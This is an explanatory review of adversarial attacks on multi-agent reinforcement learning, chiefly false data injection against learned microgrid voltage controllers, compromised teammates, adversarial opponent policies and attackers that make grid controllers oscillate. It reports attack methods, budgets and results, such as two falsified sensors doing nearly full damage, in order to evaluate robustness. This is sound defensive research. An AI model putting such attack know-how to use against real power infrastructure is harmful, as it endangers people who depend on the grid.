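A microgrid is a small power network with its own generators and loads, such as a hospital campus with solar panels and batteries. It can draw on the main grid or disconnect and run alone, which engineers call islanded operation. In an islanded microgrid, the generators must together keep the voltage steady without help from the main grid. Many connect through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current, and software sets each inverter's output voltage.

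Two layers of control share this work. Primary control runs inside each generator and needs no communication. It lowers the voltage slightly as the generator supplies more reactive power, the part of the power that flows back and forth without doing net work:

$$v_i^{*}=V_{n,i}-n_iQ_i.$$

Here $v_i^{*}$ is the target voltage of generator $i$, $Q_i$ is its reactive power and $n_i$ is a fixed coefficient. This rule, called droop, lets generators share the load without exchanging data, but it leaves the voltage a little off target. Secondary control corrects the error by adjusting the reference $V_{n,i}$. Researchers propose using learning agents for secondary control, which depends on measurements that an attacker may be able to falsify.

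Engineers usually express voltages per unit (p.u.), as a fraction of the nominal value. In a 380-volt microgrid, 1.00 p.u. is 380 volts and 0.05 p.u. is 19 volts.

### Four generators and a 38-volt budget

Shereen, Kazari and Dán (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control*, simulated a 380-volt islanded microgrid with four generators and two loads. They describe it as the first study of false data injection against MARL secondary control. The network is tiny and the work is three years old, but the paper describes the physics, the attacker and the competing controllers in enough detail to check what the result depends on.

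Each generator is an agent. It observes its own voltage and frequency, now and one step earlier, and sets its own voltage reference 200 times a second. It receives nothing from its neighbours. The reward is a slightly altered version of one that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *PowerNet*, had designed for the same kind of control:

$$r_i=\begin{cases}0.05-|1-v_i|, & 0.95\le v_i\le 1.05,\\ -|1-v_i|, & 0.8\le v_i<0.95\ \text{ or }\ 1.05<v_i\le 1.2,\\ -20, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

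At nominal voltage an agent earns 0.05, and the reward shrinks to zero at the edge of the good band. Just past the edge it drops to −0.05 and keeps falling. The penalty of 20 outside the outer limits trains agents to avoid a collapse above all else. The reward covers only the voltage at the generators, and Chen and colleagues warn in the PowerNet paper that voltages elsewhere in the network can still leave the normal range.

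The attacker may shift every voltage reading by up to 0.1 p.u., or 38 volts, and every frequency reading by up to 0.6 hertz. This budget is generous, because it can make a healthy voltage of 1.00 p.u. appear as 1.10, well outside the good band. The attacker also knows the microgrid's electrical parameters and uses them to build a simulator to practise in.

The attacker then trains a policy with PPO, the single-agent form of MAPPO, to minimise the agents' total reward. The policy outputs the false readings directly. That approach worked poorly for Zhou and Liu in StarCraft, but this attacker only has to choose a voltage shift and a frequency shift for each of four generators, eight numbers in all.

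Shereen and colleagues attacked four voltage controllers. Two were learned, one with PPO and one with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a simpler method without PPO's limit on how far the policy moves in one update. The other two were model-based, meaning engineers wrote the control law from equations. The paper calls them MPC, which uses readings from neighbouring generators, and MPC-R, a version meant to resist false neighbour data. The same model-based law controlled frequency in every case.

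Training took 25,000 episodes for each learned controller and 20,000 for each attack. Each episode lasted 1.2 seconds. Loads varied by up to 20% between episodes and 5% within one.

### The attack trained on the wrong controller

An attacker may not know which controller the operator uses. To test this case, Shereen and colleagues trained an attack against each controller and then applied it to all four. The figures give the largest voltage deviation, in p.u., averaged over the generators:

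| Controller under attack | Attack trained on PPO | Attack trained on A2C | Attack trained on MPC-R | Attack trained on MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.048 | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| A2C | 0.064 | 0.068 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
| MPC-R | 0.105 | 0.114 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| MPC | 0.143 | 0.144 | 0.169 | 0.166 |

Take the PPO controller first. The attack trained specifically against it causes a deviation of 0.048, which is inside the good band. A tester who stopped there would report that the controller holds its voltage under a worst-case attack. But the attack trained against MPC causes 0.066 on the same controller, about 25 volts, and passes the 0.05 edge. The supposedly optimal attack was the weakest of the four. (These are averages, so 0.048 doesn't guarantee that every generator stayed inside the band in every episode.)

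The attack trained against PPO is the weakest in every row, even against PPO itself. An attack that had specialised too narrowly would do well against PPO and badly elsewhere, so the attacker seems instead to have learned less from training against PPO. Shereen and colleagues suggest that this is because the learned controllers choose actions partly at random, which makes it hard for the attacker to tell which false reading caused which result, whereas the model-based controllers respond smoothly.

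If that is right, the controller seemed robust partly because it was hard to train an attacker against it. Randomness in the policy hid the weakness from an attacker trained on that policy but didn't help against one trained on a different controller. Keeping the controller secret would also give little protection here, since an attacker who wrongly assumes a textbook controller does more harm than one who knows the actual controller.

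A second possible explanation is the mismatch between the attacker's objective and the reported measure. The attacker maximises the sum of negative rewards over all generators and the whole episode, while the table reports the maximum deviation. Compared with an attack that causes a brief spike, one that holds four voltages moderately wrong for a second may produce a larger sum but a smaller maximum deviation. The paper doesn't separate the two explanations.

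The ranking of controllers stays the same when each is judged by the strongest attack in its row. The deviations are 0.169 for MPC, 0.133 for MPC-R, 0.089 for A2C and 0.066 for PPO. PPO's advantage over MPC shrinks from a factor of 3.5, when each faces its own attack, to about 2.6, which is still large. Shereen and colleagues conclude that MARL could be a significant step towards attack-resilient microgrids.

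They also varied how many generators the attacker could reach. For almost every controller and attack, falsifying the readings of two generators did nearly as much harm as falsifying all four. An operator who secured half the sensors would therefore have prevented little of the harm. The quadratic safety bound of Zhu and colleagues gives no reason to expect damage to level off so early.

### Learning, or just a different feedback loop?

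Does the gap come from learning? The controllers differ in several other ways, and the most important one is visible in the model-based law itself. "MPC" normally stands for model predictive control, in which a controller predicts ahead and optimises its next moves. The law printed in the paper does neither:

$$\dot V_{n,i}=-c_v\left[g_i(v_i-v_{\text{ref}})+\sum_{j}a_{ij}\big(v_i+n_iQ_i-v_j-n_jQ_j\big)\right].$$

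The first term in the bracket is the generator's own error, weighted by $g_i$. The second compares the generator with each neighbour $j$, where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the two communicate and 0 if not. The gain $c_v$ sets how fast the reference changes. The left side is the reference's rate of change, so the reference keeps moving as long as the bracket is not zero. Engineers call this integral control.

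A stripped-down loop with one generator shows why integral control matters under attack. Let $x$ be the true voltage error, $\delta$ the false shift in the reading, and $d$ a voltage drop caused by load. Suppose first that the controller simply answers each reading in proportion, with strength $k$. Once the loop settles,

$$x=-k(x+\delta)-d\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=-\frac{k}{1+k}\,\delta-\frac{1}{1+k}\,d.$$

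The two fractions add up to one. With $k=1$, a false shift of 0.1 moves the true voltage by 0.05, and half of any genuine drop goes uncorrected. A smaller $k$ passes on less of the false shift but also corrects less of the genuine drop. At the other extreme, integral control keeps adjusting until the measured deviation $x+\delta$ is zero, so it removes the genuine drop completely and passes on the whole false shift.

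The learned agents receive only the current and previous readings, so nothing in their inputs accumulates error over time. In the simple loop, they should pass on only part of the attacker's false voltage, while the integral law should pass on all of it. Shereen and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they varied the voltage budget. Damage grew about linearly, and each extra unit of false voltage added more than one unit of deviation for the model-based controllers, but not for the learned ones. The simple loop doesn't fully explain the results, since the 0.166 deviation is well above the 0.1 budget. Overshoot and false differences between neighbours may account for the excess.

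The random attack fits this explanation too. Its shifts were uniform between zero and the maximum, so on average every sensor read 0.05 p.u. high. An integral controller would respond by lowering the true voltage by about 0.05 p.u. Random attacks on MPC caused more damage than trained attacks on the learned controllers. Shereen and colleagues present this as evidence that MARL is resilient, but it may instead be evidence of a weakness in integral control.

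The comparison lacks a useful baseline, a controller that ignores its sensors and always sends the nominal reference. Such a controller is immune to false readings in this model but cannot correct droop. Any claim that one controller resists attack better should therefore be reported alongside that controller's performance on genuine disturbances. The comparison would also be cleaner if the model-based law were proportional, or if the learned agents also observed their accumulated error.

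*DynaTrust-VVC* (Rafy, Hasan and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example of a conventional design that copes quite well under attack. It simulated ten solar inverters on a standard 123-bus distribution feeder, using a proportional droop law with hard limits on each inverter's output. The attacks lasted four hours, and one of them shifted voltage readings at three buses by 0.035 p.u. With no defence active, an average of 99.6% of buses stayed within 5% of nominal voltage. This figure can't be compared directly with those for the four-generator microgrid, because the attack was milder and the network quite different. But it does show that not all model-based designs are fragile.

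Output limits may also matter in the microgrid. Agents in the PowerNet study choose among ten voltage references between 1.00 and 1.14 p.u., so no false reading can make them set a reference below the nominal voltage. Shereen and colleagues give no range for their learned agents. If they used a similar one, it would have limited the damage regardless of what the agents had learned. The model-based control law has no such limit.

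### Neighbours' data and a network too sparse to filter

An attacker has more ways to mislead the MPC controller than the learned agents, because only MPC uses neighbours' readings. MPC-R was meant to deal with this by following the method in *Resilient and Cybersecure Distributed Control of Inverter based Islanded Microgrids* (Bidram, Poudel and colleagues, 2020), which discards information from attacked neighbours. In the version that Shereen and colleagues tested, a generator ignores neighbours' values that are too high or too low, and must be given in advance the number of agents the attacker controls.

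Such filtering works only in a communication network with enough links, a condition called r-robustness. The four-generator microgrid doesn't meet this condition, so MPC-R, the robust baseline, used only local measurements and never applied the filtering it was designed for.

MPC-R uses only local data, as the PPO agents do, so it also happens to show how much neighbours' data contributed to the gap. Against the strongest attacks, dropping the neighbours' data reduces the deviation from 0.169 to 0.133, and switching to PPO reduces it further to 0.066. Neighbours' data thus accounts for about a third of the difference. The rest must have another cause, perhaps the integral action, the limits on actions or the learning itself.

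Going without neighbours also has a price, and it grows with the network. Chen and colleagues compared controllers without any attack, on microgrids with 6 and 20 generators. With load disturbances of 10%, the average rewards were:

| Controller | 6 generators | 20 generators |
|---|---|---|
| PowerNet, learned, with messages between neighbours | 0.240 | 0.781 |
| Independent learned agents (IA2C) | 0.206 | 0.447 |
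| Model-based (MPC) | 0.141 | 0.642 |

In the small microgrid, independent agents beat the model-based controller (MPC). In the large one they do clearly worse than it, while PowerNet still beats it. FPrint and ConseNet, two learned methods that Chen and colleagues class as non-communicative, also beat MPC there, with rewards of 0.711 and 0.705. This MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step and takes about 19 times as long to run as PowerNet, so it is almost certainly not the controller that Shereen and colleagues attacked. The design that looked safest in the attack study may therefore not scale. The best result on the larger microgrid came from agents that exchange messages, which an attacker can also target.

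### Instability on a 14-bus microgrid

A newer study sounds much less encouraging. Taher and Sarwat (2026), in *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, report that attacks drove a learned controller into instability although it had worked satisfactorily under normal conditions. They see this as a fundamental limitation of conventional cooperative reinforcement learning. The two studies differ on nearly every point that matters:

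| | Shereen and colleagues | Taher and Sarwat |
|---|---|---|
| Microgrid | 4 generators, 4 buses | 6 energy resources, 14 buses |
| Learned agents | Independent, PPO or A2C | Cooperative actor-critic |
| Information | Own voltage and frequency | Shared measurements and communication |
| Attack | False readings, up to 0.1 p.u. | False measurements, or altered voltage references |
| Model-based comparison | MPC and MPC-R | None in the abstract |
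| Outcome | Smaller deviation than model-based control | Instability |

The first study ranks controllers, and the second reports that one of them fails. These results are compatible, because a controller can deviate less than its rival under one attack and still fail under another. They would conflict if a model-based controller stayed stable under an attack that destabilised a learned one with the same information, but the abstract of the 14-bus study mentions no model-based controller. The abstract also doesn't give the size of the false measurements, which may have been larger than 0.1 p.u.

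The attack on voltage references changes the command after the policy has chosen it. In the one-generator loop, a false command acts like a load disturbance $d$. The weak proportional response that protects against false readings leaves most of a false command uncorrected, while integral control fully corrects a constant one if the sensors are accurate. So a design that does well in the four-generator study because it responds weakly could do badly in this part of the 14-bus study for the same reason. We can only guess whether that happened, but a model-based baseline would test it.

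An attacker who has access to both sensors and commands gets around either strength. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) examined a single learned agent running secondary control of an autonomous microgrid. Attacks on several channels at once triggered transient instability in voltage and frequency. Very large sensor attacks blinded the controller completely, but they were easier for operators to detect than subtle ones. Because there was only one agent, cooperation between agents can't be the cause of every such failure.

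### Training a voltage controller under attack

Some researchers have tried adversarial training, which exposes the controller to falsified observations as it learns. The clearest figures for voltage control come from *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026). They are for a single agent that sets all the equipment on a 123-bus feeder once an hour, including 20 solar inverters, capacitor banks, voltage regulators and batteries.

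The attacker sees the agent's weights and may shift each voltage reading by up to 0.1, which means 0.1 p.u. if the agent receives voltages unscaled. Chung and Zhang compared the one-step fast gradient sign method with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes 20 smaller gradient steps and keeps the result within the 0.1 limit. Over 50 simulated days, an agent without adversarial training let bus voltages break the 5% voltage limit 650 times with no attack, 3,000 times under the one-step attack and 5,437 times under PGD. The one-step attack reduced the agent's reward more, however, so reward was again a misleading measure of which attack was more dangerous.

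For adversarial training, Chung and Zhang let the agent learn undisturbed for the first 1,000 of its 9,000 episodes, then replaced the next observation with a falsified one half the time. An agent trained against PGD had no violations under PGD or the one-step attack. An agent trained against the one-step attack had no violations under that attack but 257 under PGD.

Zero violations is a striking result, but the ordinary agent was a poor baseline that broke the limits 650 times on clean data. Even without an attack, the PGD-trained agent earned a better reward than the ordinary one. Chung and Zhang suggest that the falsified observations made the agent explore more. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better training in general. The tests also reused the attack settings from training, and both attacks are designed only to cause a bad action in the current hour. Nobody tested the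 retrained agent against an attacker that plans ahead, like the one in the microgrid study.

*Adversarially Robust Reinforcement Learning for Energy Management in Microgrids with Voltage Regulation* (2026) also uses one central policy, which sends commands to household batteries. Training adds a penalty when the policy is too sensitive to distorted measurements. The paper reports that this substantially reduced undervoltage compared with ordinary PPO on the same 123-bus feeder. Neither result shows what happens when several learning agents must react to one another's mistakes.

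*Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems* (Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui, 2026) uses several agents, but they control frequency rather than voltage. Three MADDPG agents each control one area of a simulated 39-bus transmission system. In the first test, random noise on one area's frequency and power-flow readings upset that area badly and disturbed the other two. The effects lasted several seconds after the noise stopped because the agents' observations include accumulated error, so integral memory can evidently cause problems for learned controllers too.

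Dini and colleagues then retrained the agents for 100 episodes on observations shifted in the direction that most lowers the critic's value. The retrained agents kept frequency deviations acceptably small when random noise affected all three areas at once. But random noise is a weak test for agents trained against gradient attacks, and the paper reports no results against the attack used in training.

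Some work does combine several agents with voltage control. Chung and Zhang cite a 2024 method by Yang, Liu and Wu for coordinating solar inverters. Each agent learns to give weight to the most influential other agents, and training penalises policies whose actions change a lot when observations change. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had agents learn together across three coupled microgrids, on the grounds that methods with a separate environment for each agent miss the electrical coupling between the microgrids.

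## Compromised teammates and hostile opponents

An attacker who controls an agent in the same physical process as the victims can make them fail without falsifying data, so their sensor readings stay accurate. The agent may be a teammate that the victims learned to rely on, or an opponent in a competitive task, where the victim expects resistance but has trained against only a few kinds of it. As in the planned StarCraft attacks, the attacker treats the victims' fixed policies as part of the environment and learns by trial and error which actions make them fail.

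### One agent against its own team

Teams trained on a shared reward learn to operate without spare capacity. Suppose three robots must cover three landmarks, and in training each one reliably drives to its own. A robot that hung back to check on a teammate would arrive late and reduce the team's reward in almost every episode, so training discourages checking. The robots also never encounter a teammate that works against them during training. They "trust" their teammates only in the sense that their policies depend on teammates behaving as they did in training.

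Centralised training doesn't remove this dependence, because in operation each agent still acts alone. The joint policy is then a product of separate policies:

$$\pi(a^1,\dots,a^n\mid o^1,\dots,o^n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi^i(a^i\mid o^i).$$

In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues attribute the weakness to this separation, which ignores the connections between agents' actions and leaves each agent poorly equipped to recognise abnormal behaviour in a teammate. In their 2022 study, an early demonstration on very small teams, they took over one agent's actions without tampering with the others' policies or observations. Team reward fell by between 33% and 89.6%, depending on the task.

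Two of the tasks used MADDPG. In cooperative navigation, three agents had to cover three landmarks. In physical deception, two agents had to keep an opponent from working out which of two landmarks was the target, while at least one agent stayed close to it. The third task, a StarCraft battle of three marines against three, used QMIX.

Liu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the compromised agent's actions. The simplest replaced them with random ones. A "strategically timed" attack intervened when the agent's own policy strongly preferred one action over another, on the assumption that such moments matter most. A "counterfactual" attacker learned to change the teammates' next actions as much as possible, and a "zero-sum" attacker learned to minimise the team's reward. When the attacker knew the policies and intervened at every step, the results were:

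| Measure | No attack | Random | Timed | Counterfactual | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks covered (of 3) | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Distance to target landmark | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| StarCraft battles won | 95.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The timed attack caused the reward losses of 33% to 89.6%, but random actions did about as much damage in navigation and StarCraft. Liu and colleagues credit the timed attack's strength to its choice of moments, but this can't explain its results at full rate, when both attacks intervene at every step. Timing did help in StarCraft when the attacker intervened less often. When the attacker intervened at a quarter of the steps, the team won 18% of its battles under the timed attack and 32% under the random one. In navigation, timing made no difference even then.

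The navigation figures are the better evidence that the harm is disproportionate. If each agent contributed a third of the coverage, losing one would leave about 1.07 landmarks covered. The team covered only half a landmark on average, so the two intact agents must also have done worse. In a replay of the counterfactual attack, for example, the compromised agent left a landmark just before a teammate reached another, and the teammate then stood between the two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode.

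Liu and colleagues point out that an honest agent may deviate because it sees only part of the situation. They suggest checking agents' short-term behaviour during operation rather than simply excluding an agent that misbehaves, but they didn't test this.

### Adversarial Minority Influence

A compromised agent that acts randomly mostly just stops contributing to the team. It should do more damage if it can also mislead the other agents. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this, called AMI. The attacker controls one agent, doesn't know the other agents' weights or rewards, and can't alter their observations. The attacker uses the full state while training in a simulator, but afterwards the compromised agent acts only on its own observations.

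The method first needs a measure of influence. Li and colleagues train a network $p_\phi$ to predict each victim's next action from the state and everyone's current actions. A common measure of how two agents' actions depend on each other is mutual information:

$$I(a_t^{\alpha};\hat a_{t+1}^{i}\mid s_t,\mathbf a_t^{\nu})=H(\hat a_{t+1}^{i}\mid s_t,\mathbf a_t^{\nu})-H(\hat a_{t+1}^{i}\mid s_t,a_t^{\alpha},\mathbf a_t^{\nu}).$$

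Here $a_t^{\alpha}$ is the attacker's action, $\mathbf a_t^{\nu}$ the victims' actions, $\hat a_{t+1}^{i}$ the predicted next action of victim $i$, and $H$ the entropy, or uncertainty. The difference measures how much the attacker's action helps to predict the victim's next action.

Mutual information is a poor objective for an attacker because it counts dependence in both directions. If the attacker learns to turn north whenever a victim is about to, their actions become strongly related even though the victim has not changed its behaviour. This is also the easy way to score well, since the attacker is still learning and the victims are frozen. Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term, which rewards this conformity.

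The first term alone would reward the attacker for making victims unpredictable, which needn't hurt the team much. So they replace it with a measure of how close each victim comes to a chosen harmful action:

$$I_t=\sum_i d\!\left(\mathbb E_{\tilde a\sim\pi^{\alpha}}\!\left[p_\phi(\hat a_{t+1}^{i}\mid s_t,\tilde a,\mathbf a_t^{\nu})\right],\,a_{t+1}^{\tau,i}\right).$$

The expectation averages over the attacker's possible actions under its policy $\pi^{\alpha}$. The target action for victim $i$ is $a_{t+1}^{\tau,i}$, and $d$ grows as the prediction gets closer to the target. For discrete actions, $d$ is minus the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and target probabilities. As an invented example, suppose a victim will go north with probability 0.7, stay with 0.2 and go east with 0.1, and the target is to stay. Then $d=-(0.7+0.8+0.1)=-1.6$. If the attacker's behaviour changes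 these probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, $d$ rises to −1.0.

A second learning agent, the targeted adversarial oracle, chooses the targets. It sees the full state and earns the attacker's reward, so it learns which combination of victims' actions leads to defeat later on, even if no single action looks bad. It also learns what the attacker can achieve. If a victim is hard to influence, the oracle's targets become less specific, and keeping the victim away from its best action is enough. The compromised agent then maximises

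$$r_t^{\text{AMI}}=r_t^{\alpha}+\lambda I_t,$$

where $r_t^{\alpha}$ rewards damage to the team and $\lambda$ sets the weight of influence. The oracle plays no part once training ends.

Li and colleagues tested AMI on teams trained with MAPPO, in six StarCraft tasks and six in which agents control the joints of a simulated robot. AMI did more damage than four competing attacks in 10 of the 12 tasks. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the victims split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, and spread their fire over many enemies instead of concentrating it. Removing either the one-way measure or the targets weakened the attack. Adding ordinary mutual information often made the attack weaker than using no influence term, which supports the argument for dropping the second term.

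The AMI experiments also included ten small wheeled robots that had to gather in one place. The robots learned their policies in simulation and kept them fixed during ten physical trials of each attack. AMI beat every competing attack by a statistically significant margin. Under the competing attacks, the compromised robot drove away and the rest gathered as usual, whereas under AMI one of the other robots joined the compromised robot instead of the main group.

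Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that AMI's results don't separate deception from the loss of a team member. They found that one agent acting at random could also severely raise a team's failure rate. This criticism is fair for the StarCraft results and also applies to the 2022 study. It applies less to the robot trials, where the team lost one member under every attack but only AMI drew a second one away. Still, the effect on the robots was modest, because the attacker swayed only one of nine victims, far short of a majority.

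### Opponents that win without playing well

In competitive settings, an attacker can act as an opponent without breaking into any system. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked published policies for simulated two-player contests between robots. The victims had learned through self-play, in which an agent trains against current or earlier versions of opponents that are also learning. The attacker controlled only the opposing robot's body and could not tamper with the victim's observations or read its weights.

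Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's policy and trained an adversary against it with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversary, playing the blocker, lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out whether the sight of the adversary caused this, they "blinded" the runner by fixing its reading of the opponent's position at a typical starting value. The share of games won by the blocker was:

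| Runner | Normal blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Blinded | 78% | 1% |

A runner that can't see its opponent does worse against a normal blocker but is almost completely protected against the adversary. The adversary therefore wins through what the runner observes, not by being a strong player in general. Blockers that were limp or moved at random won less than 1% of their games, so strange behavior alone doesn't explain the result.

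The attack's form and success depend on the game. In sumo wrestling, a player that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. It did much worse against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions with which to mislead the victim, 15 instead of 24. Four-legged robots are probably also harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't rule out that explanation.

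*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later removed physical contact. A simulated robot had to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated person stayed on the other side of a road that neither could cross. The person could affect the robot only by being seen. In one episode, an adversary trained to reduce the robot's reward learned that loitering near a corner made the robot freeze. During training, the robot had seen people move only at random.

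### What equilibrium play would guarantee

Whether an opponent can exploit a policy is an old question in game theory. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Here is a small version of the runner's game, with invented numbers for the runner's chance of getting through:

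| | Blocker goes left | Blocker goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Runner goes left | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Runner goes right | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A runner that goes left a quarter of the time gets through half the time, whatever the blocker does. Against a blocker on the left, for example, its chance is $0.25\times0.2+0.75\times0.6=0.5$. A blocker that picks each side half the time limits any runner to a 0.5 chance. These two strategies are the equilibrium, and 0.5 is the value of the game. The runner can announce its strategy in advance and still keep that 0.5 chance, as long as the blocker can't predict the individual choices.

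Now take a runner that always goes left. Against the blocker that picks sides evenly it still gets through half the time, so a test against that opponent would find nothing wrong. Against a blocker that always goes left, its chance drops to 0.2. The exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is the gap between the value $v$ and its result against the worst opponent $\mu$:

$$e(\pi)=v-\min_{\mu}u(\pi,\mu),$$

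where $u$ is the runner's expected result. Here it is $0.5-0.2=0.3$. The blocker that causes this loss is a bad player, since any runner that goes right gets past it 60% of the time.

A trained adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better adversary might exist. The sumo contest is symmetric, so its value is one half if a draw counts as half a win. The victim that lost 88% of its games therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.38. A failed attack proves much less, because the attacker's training may simply have gone badly. This seems to have happened with the attack trained on the PPO voltage controller.

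Self-play often falls short of equilibrium because each side adapts to the opponents it happens to meet. In the small game, if the runner favours the left, the blocker learns to go left, the runner then learns to go right, and the pair may keep cycling. In games with many possible states, both sides may also settle on strategies that small changes can't improve, though larger changes might. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work even then, since the adversary starts from random behaviour and can find a very different strategy, such as lying on the ground. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, cite a similar case from the board game Go, where adversaries beat a superhuman program in over 77% of games but lost to ordinary amateurs.

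Retraining against a known adversary doesn't bring a policy to equilibrium either. Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner on a mix of the adversary and the normal blocker, which cut the adversary's wins from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first. But it won by tripping the runner, so the retraining seems to have removed the original confusion.

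With three or more players, playing an exact equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player its equilibrium payoff. Suppose three players each choose A or B, and a player who is alone in its choice pays one unit to each of the others. If everyone chooses at random, each player breaks even on average and nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two players secretly agree to choose the same letter, the third, still playing its equilibrium strategy, is alone half the time and loses one unit per round on average.

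The equilibrium also depends on every player pursuing the stated reward. One calculated for drivers who all want to arrive safely gives little information about a driver who wants to cause a crash. Similarly, Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative task such as driving. An optimal joint policy for a team with a shared reward may also be exploitable, since it may leave each member completely dependent on the others.

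Equilibria are also hard to compute. Ma and colleagues note that finding or approximating one in a competition with many agents is at least as hard as the hardest problems in the class PPAD. These problems always have a solution, but no known method finds it quickly in every case. Ma and colleagues conclude that deployed MARL policies are exploitable. Hardness concerns the worst cases, so it makes exploitability likely but doesn't prove it for any particular policy.

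### Opponents with a partial view

Gleave and colleagues' adversaries observed the whole contest between two robots. Ma and colleagues studied contests between teams, where attackers might not see all their victims because some were hidden by noise or obstacles, out of range, or in a region the attackers could not observe. In the main task, two or three predators chased one to four faster prey, which the attacker controlled.

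SUB-PLAY splits the problem according to how many victims an attacking agent can see. With three predators as the victims, there are four cases, from none visible to all three, and each agent learns a separate policy for each case. Some of these cases can be rare. For example, if an agent sees each predator independently with probability 0.75, it sees none of them in only one step out of 64 on average ($0.25^3$). The policy for that case would have very little training data, so agents also share experience between cases, mostly between neighbouring ones such as one visible predator and two.

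The attack reduced the predators' performance to 52% of the baseline under noisy observation, 56% under limited range and 59% with a hidden region. Performance here combines how often the predators caught prey and how often they collided with it. The baseline is weak because its prey move in a straight line at constant speed until they hit something, so any prey that flees sensibly would do better. The comparison with prey trained by self-play is more informative. SUB-PLAY beat both self-play and the earlier method of training one policy against frozen victims in 94% to 100% of the settings, depending on the observation limit and the measure.

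It is less clear how far this counts as exploiting a flaw. In one version of the noisy task, the predators caught prey in 49% of episodes when the prey saw everything and in 54% when the prey couldn't see them at all. Ma and colleagues observed the prey racing to the edge of the map and staying there. Because the prey is faster, it may need to know little about its pursuers to do this, and the tactic might work against many predator policies. But the victims' networks did respond differently to SUB-PLAY than to normal prey.

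### Attacks by bystanders

Peng and colleagues study attackers that are neutral agents in the contest, such as other cars on a road or soldiers who belong to neither army. These attackers have no access to the victims' policies or rewards, and they observe only part of the situation while acting. During training, however, they receive the outcome of each episode for the victims.

Without the victims' reward, the attacker needs another objective. Peng and colleagues build one from ways in which the task can fail, mainly damage to the victims and delay. A recurrent network $M$, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, estimates a reward for each step from the attackers' partial observations $o_t$. Its training minimises

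$$\left(R_{\text{end}}-\sum_{t=1}^{l}M(o_t)\right)^2,$$

where $l$ is the length of the episode and $R_{\text{end}}$ is a score for the final outcome, high if the victims failed and zero if they succeeded. The network thus spreads one result over the steps that led to it. The attackers then learn with QMIX. The victims' success rates fell in every task:

| Task | Victims | No attack | Under attack |
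|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one marine against one | 1 | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight marines against eight | 8 | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed armies | 10 | 96% | 0% |
| Highway driving | 3 | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | 1 | 72% | 28% |

The attackers are "neutral" in that they have no role in the victims' task, but they can still get in the way. Three attacking cars shared the highway with three victims and two other vehicles, and three attackers faced a single victim at the intersection. Cars that merely drove badly would also cause failures in such traffic.

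Comparing the new method with a conventional reward helps to separate learned attacks from mere obstruction. On the highway, neutral cars trained with the conventional reward lowered success by about 25 percentage points, while those trained with the new method lowered it by 90. At the intersection, the reductions were 30 and 45 points, so much of the damage there didn't depend on the new reward. On a difficult StarCraft map, both methods lowered success by 90 points.

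On one StarCraft map, retraining the victims raised their win rate under attack from zero to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. An operator who expects attacks to be rare would be better off without that defence.

### Opposing goals on one power grid

Few studies of hostile agents model a physical plant. Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs*, simulated a medium-voltage grid on which one party tries to keep the voltage steady and another tries to disturb it. ("DERs" are distributed energy resources, such as solar plants.) The attacker controls the solar plants at three buses. Six other buses follow a fixed rule for reactive power $q$:

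$$q(t+1)=\left[q(t)-D\,(V(t)-1)\right]^{+},$$

where $V$ is the voltage per unit, $D$ sets the size of each correction, and the bracket keeps the result within the equipment's limits. Like the model-based law in the microgrid study, this rule keeps adjusting until the measured error disappears.

An earlier analysis by Ju and Lin showed that an attacker who varies its own reactive power can make such controllers oscillate and do nearly twice the damage its own capacity would allow. The controllers measure the voltage correctly and respond as designed, but their responses add to the disturbance. Ju and Lin's calculation held sunshine and consumption constant. Veith and colleagues added year-round weather data and changing demand, and used a learning agent as the attacker, which read only the voltages at its own buses. The agent rediscovered the oscillation without information about the grid's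 layout or the controllers' rule, even though its reward penalised voltages close to normal, which discouraged oscillation.

The attacker here exploited victims that had learned nothing, so a fixed, predictable response can be enough for an opponent to exploit, even without a neural network behind it. Veith and colleagues want controllers that keep adapting, but they didn't test one against this attacker.

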